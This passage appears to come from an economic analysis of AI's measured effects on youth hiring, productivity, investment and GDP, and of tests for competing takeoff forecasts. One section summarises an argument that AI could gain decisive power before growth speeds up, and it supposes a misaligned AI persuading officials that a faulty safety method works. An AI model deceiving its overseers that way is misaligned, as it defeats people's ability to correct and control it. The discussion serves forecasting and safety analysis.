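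If current AI agents worked like new employees, profits should rise soon after companies start using them. Many more large companies now use agents, but the share with a large profit effect is still 6%. So today's agents probably aren't close substitutes for employees in most companies. We can't infer from this how quickly companies would adopt agents that were close substitutes.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

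The best-known evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used ADP payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US workers a month and sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with or do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

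The gap in young workers' employment comes mostly from companies hiring fewer of them, and it is concentrated in occupations where people delegate tasks to AI. Where AI mostly helps workers do their own tasks, employment is flat or rising. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew about 6%.

The study compares people of the same age in different jobs, so a general slump in youth hiring can't explain the result. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap remains after adjusting for interest rates and remote work, and after excluding technology companies. The method still can't separate AI from other changes that affected the same jobs at the same time. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. Some of the occupations had also started to diverge before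 ChatGPT's release. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions other US and British studies that find weaker hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs beginning in 2022, which is too early for ChatGPT to explain all of the weakening.

The 19% also overstates how many jobs have disappeared. Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 100 young people, and five would-be programmers become electricians instead. The two groups then employ 95 and 105, a gap of almost 10%, although total employment is still 200. In the ADP sample, total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds is only about 2% lower than in November 2022.

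The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about chatbots and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT came out, adopting chatbots had made almost no difference to either. Comparing adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation controls for anything that affects the whole occupation, such as higher interest rates, but it also misses any effect of AI that both groups share. If every software company hires fewer beginners because it expects AI to write more code, the comparison won't show it. Companies also choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already be growing faster. The Danish data also end before AI agents became good at long tasks.

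The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, without a noticeable fall in total employment. This is close to the American pattern, and in both countries it is hard to separate the effect of AI from other causes. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must have caused at least part of the decline.

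Together, these studies make it plausible that AI has reduced some entry-level hiring, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A diffusion-limited view predicts small effects that start with the easiest tasks, and so does a fast-takeoff view in which AI isn't yet good enough to replace experienced people. If AI could already do whole jobs, it should have hurt older workers too, which evidently hasn't happened on a large scale.

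Layoff announcements are even less informative. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. Monthly layoffs peaked at 38,579 in May 2026, by another firm's count, and had fallen to 1,265 by October. These figures leave out jobs that companies never advertised. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports Goldman's finding that companies have historically held off on automation layoffs until downturns. If that is still true, a low number of layoffs during an expansion is weak evidence of how many jobs AI could replace.

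### Productivity and the data center boom

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). That is well above the average of 3.1% since 1947, but quarterly growth varies a lot. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth.

Output per hour of work is a better measure of what AI does for the economy. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026). Over the full year, it rose 2.1% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), about the average since the Second World War.

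These numbers could easily hide a real benefit from AI. If a third of workers use AI every week and it makes them 5% more productive overall, economy-wide productivity would be about 1.7% higher, or half a percentage point a year since 2023. Annual productivity growth often varies by more than that for unrelated reasons. So the data are consistent with modest gains from AI or none, and they rule out only the claim that AI has already transformed the economy. Proponents of the diffusion-limited view predicted roughly this, as did people who expect the economy to react late.

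AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. Lichtenberg reports that US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion a year above its 2022 level, or 2.1% of GDP. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while home building shrank by 3.3% (Rainey, 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*).

A rise of 2.1% of GDP spread over four years is about half a percentage point of growth a year, before subtracting imports. GDP counts only domestic production, so if an American company buys a $30,000 chip from Taiwan, statisticians add $30,000 to investment and subtract $30,000 for the import, leaving GDP unchanged. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.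 The net contribution was therefore close to zero, not counting the construction of data centers and power stations, which employs people in the US.

Goldman estimates that jobs exposed to data center construction are 319,000 above their normal trend, more than all the layoffs blamed on AI. But data centers compete with other projects for workers and materials. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that investment in other structures has been falling since early 2025. He also credits AI with much of the growth in consumer spending, because people whose shares have risen spend more. These effects make it very hard to say how much the economy would have grown without the AI boom.

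Computer prices rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Nordhaus expected the price of capital goods to fall faster as a singularity approached, so by his test the increase is evidence against one. However, prices are rising because of a rush to buy chips, which could happen if investors expected an intelligence explosion or if they were caught up in a bubble.

The investment boom is therefore better evidence of what companies believe about AI than of what AI can do. It is also still small compared with the investment in models that predict explosive growth. Companies worldwide will spend just over $1 trillion on AI in 2026, roughly 1% of world output, whereas the estimate for 2025 from GATE, one of these models, was about 25%.

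Revenue is better evidence than investment because it depends on customers finding AI worth paying for. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that the company's annualized revenue would pass $20 billion by the end of that year. That was less than 0.1% of US GDP. If it then tripled every year, it would reach about 5% of today's GDP by the end of 2029, and AI would be clearly visible in the national accounts. On a diffusion-limited view, growth will slow once the most eager customers have signed up. Fast growth from such a small base is compatible with both views, but revenue could distinguish between them in a few years.

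### Could GDP speed up too late?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that GDP is a poor measure of how close AI is to being dangerous, or of how fast takeoff is. For safety, he thinks the important event is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe. The abilities AI needs to bring that about differ from those it needs to speed up GDP growth, and each effect follows after its own delay, so he sees no reason why the two should arrive together.

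An AI system that costs $1 million a day to run could be a bargain for a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist, but it would be too expensive for bookkeeping. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than the people it replaces, and companies have to design robots, build factories and get permission to use them. By contrast, an AI system with bad goals might only have to persuade officials that a faulty safety method works.

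Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as his historical example. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and controlled ports along the coasts of Africa and Asia. But world output was still growing at about its old pace, so GDP statistics would have been no use to the people the Spanish conquered.

The example shows that power can shift long before growth accelerates, but not that this is likely with AI. AI companies usually sell their models cheaply to anyone, which European powers didn't do with their ships and guns. Christiano's prediction of a visible acceleration depends on weaker systems being extremely valuable before anyone builds a dangerous one. The investment boom somewhat supports his view, since AI progress has attracted a lot of money within a few years. But US productivity growth is ordinary even though METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast,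 so AI research can evidently speed up without the economy doing so.

A company might also keep its best systems for its own research. GDP might then not reflect the world's most important AI, because nobody outside the company would be using it.

### Gains that GDP misses

Economists also have reason not to rely on GDP because it measures what people pay for, not how much they benefit. If someone used to pay a lawyer $300 to write a letter and now gets an equally good one from a free chatbot, GDP falls by $300 even though that person is better off. GDP recovers if the lawyer does other work instead, but it no longer includes the letter. Statisticians try to adjust for better and cheaper products, but this is difficult when the new product is very different from the old one.

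Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 how much Americans would have to be paid to give up generative AI. Their estimate implied that consumers gained about $97 billion in 2024 beyond what they paid. That gain, about 0.3% of US GDP, is large compared with AI companies' revenue but tiny compared with the gains that explosive growth would bring.

GDP can also leave out work that companies do to prepare for AI. When employees spend months reorganizing records so that an AI agent can use them, their wages count as a cost, but the improved records usually don't count as an investment. As a result, measured productivity is too low at first and too high later. Supporters of the diffusion-limited view can therefore expect some of today's missing gains to appear within a few years.

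Mismeasurement could plausibly hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth a year, or perhaps a whole point, but it couldn't hide explosive growth. To miss 30% growth in a single year, statisticians would have to overlook about $10 trillion of new output, or roughly $29,000 for every American.

### What the fast-takeoff view predicts instead

If the decisive changes can come before GDP accelerates, ordinary growth can't refute the fast-takeoff view, and its supporters can't count a quarter of 4.3% growth as evidence for it. This makes Kokotajlo's version nearly untestable by GDP, but GDP data could disprove other forecasts. Aschenbrenner's will be wrong if growth doesn't reach 30% within a decade, and Christiano's will be wrong if output doubles in one year without first doubling over four years.

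Kokotajlo's version still predicts that AI will take over more and more of the work in AI laboratories, and that each generation of AI will shorten the time to the next, even without a matching increase in staff and chips. If a laboratory automated nearly all of its research but progress continued at the same speed for years, that would be strong evidence against the theory, whatever happened to GDP.

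He also suggests judging a takeoff by whether smaller AI failures give warning, how many projects are near the lead and how worried people are. These matter more for safety than GDP does, but they are much harder to measure, so two people could easily watch the same events and disagree about whether takeoff had been slow.

### Shenk's three tests

In a May 2026 article in AI Frontiers, Anton Shenk proposed tests for the three assumptions he thinks explain most of the gap between forecasts. He judged that skeptics of large growth effects were "winning on points", though perhaps only for now. Newer data support that judgment on some tests more than on others.

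Acemoglu thinks AI will mostly be limited to tasks with a clear measure of success, such as transcribing audio, while Korinek expects it to progress to harder ones. Shenk proposes watching wages to test this. If copywriters' pay falls but nurses' and teachers' pay doesn't, Acemoglu is right. If pay gaps between occupations shrink faster than retraining can explain, AI is moving into hard tasks, but in May the gaps weren't shrinking.

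Wages now look like a poor indicator, because the ADP study found that companies have adjusted hiring and left base pay mostly unchanged. Employment is more informative, and so far it follows Acemoglu's pattern. Goldman finds job losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In the ADP data, young people have lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers have gained in those that depend on practice. But AI that was gradually progressing to harder tasks would also start with the easy ones, so the test can't distinguish Acemoglu's view from Korinek's until AI has had time to either reach harder tasks or stall.

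To judge whether the economy can absorb AI, Shenk looks at whether adoption is accelerating in regulated sectors that employ many people, such as health care. A plateau there would mean that licensing, liability and similar obstacles are holding adoption back. Shenk wrote that AI use was below 10% in most sectors. That figure may reflect the older, narrower Census question, since the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the overall rate at 17–20% from December to May.

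Adoption has kept rising since then, but unevenly. Gallup finds that 44% of technology employees use AI every day, compared with 8–17% in the seven industries that use it least. Education, like technology and finance, has adopted AI quickly. It is among the leading sectors in national Census data published in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, although using AI to plan lessons doesn't automate much teaching. The skeptics' lead on this test has probably narrowed. Overall adoption hasn't plateaued, but there is little sign that companies have reorganized around AI.

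To judge whether AI can automate innovation, Shenk would look for more patents per research dollar, shorter times from starting a project to filing a patent, and more successful drug trials. The most important sign would be research output that grows with computing power instead of the number of researchers. Shenk saw no such shift in May.

This verdict has held up less well than the others. AI has since solved several famous open problems in mathematics, and a lab can work on more of them by running more copies of a model. AI has probably also sped up AI research at Anthropic. AI can work entirely on a computer in both fields, so these cases don't show that it can speed up medicine or materials science, where someone still has to run physical experiments. The US patent office usually publishes an application 18 months after filing, and a new drug typically spends years in trials, so even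 a large acceleration that began this summer would barely appear in patent or drug-trial data before 2028.
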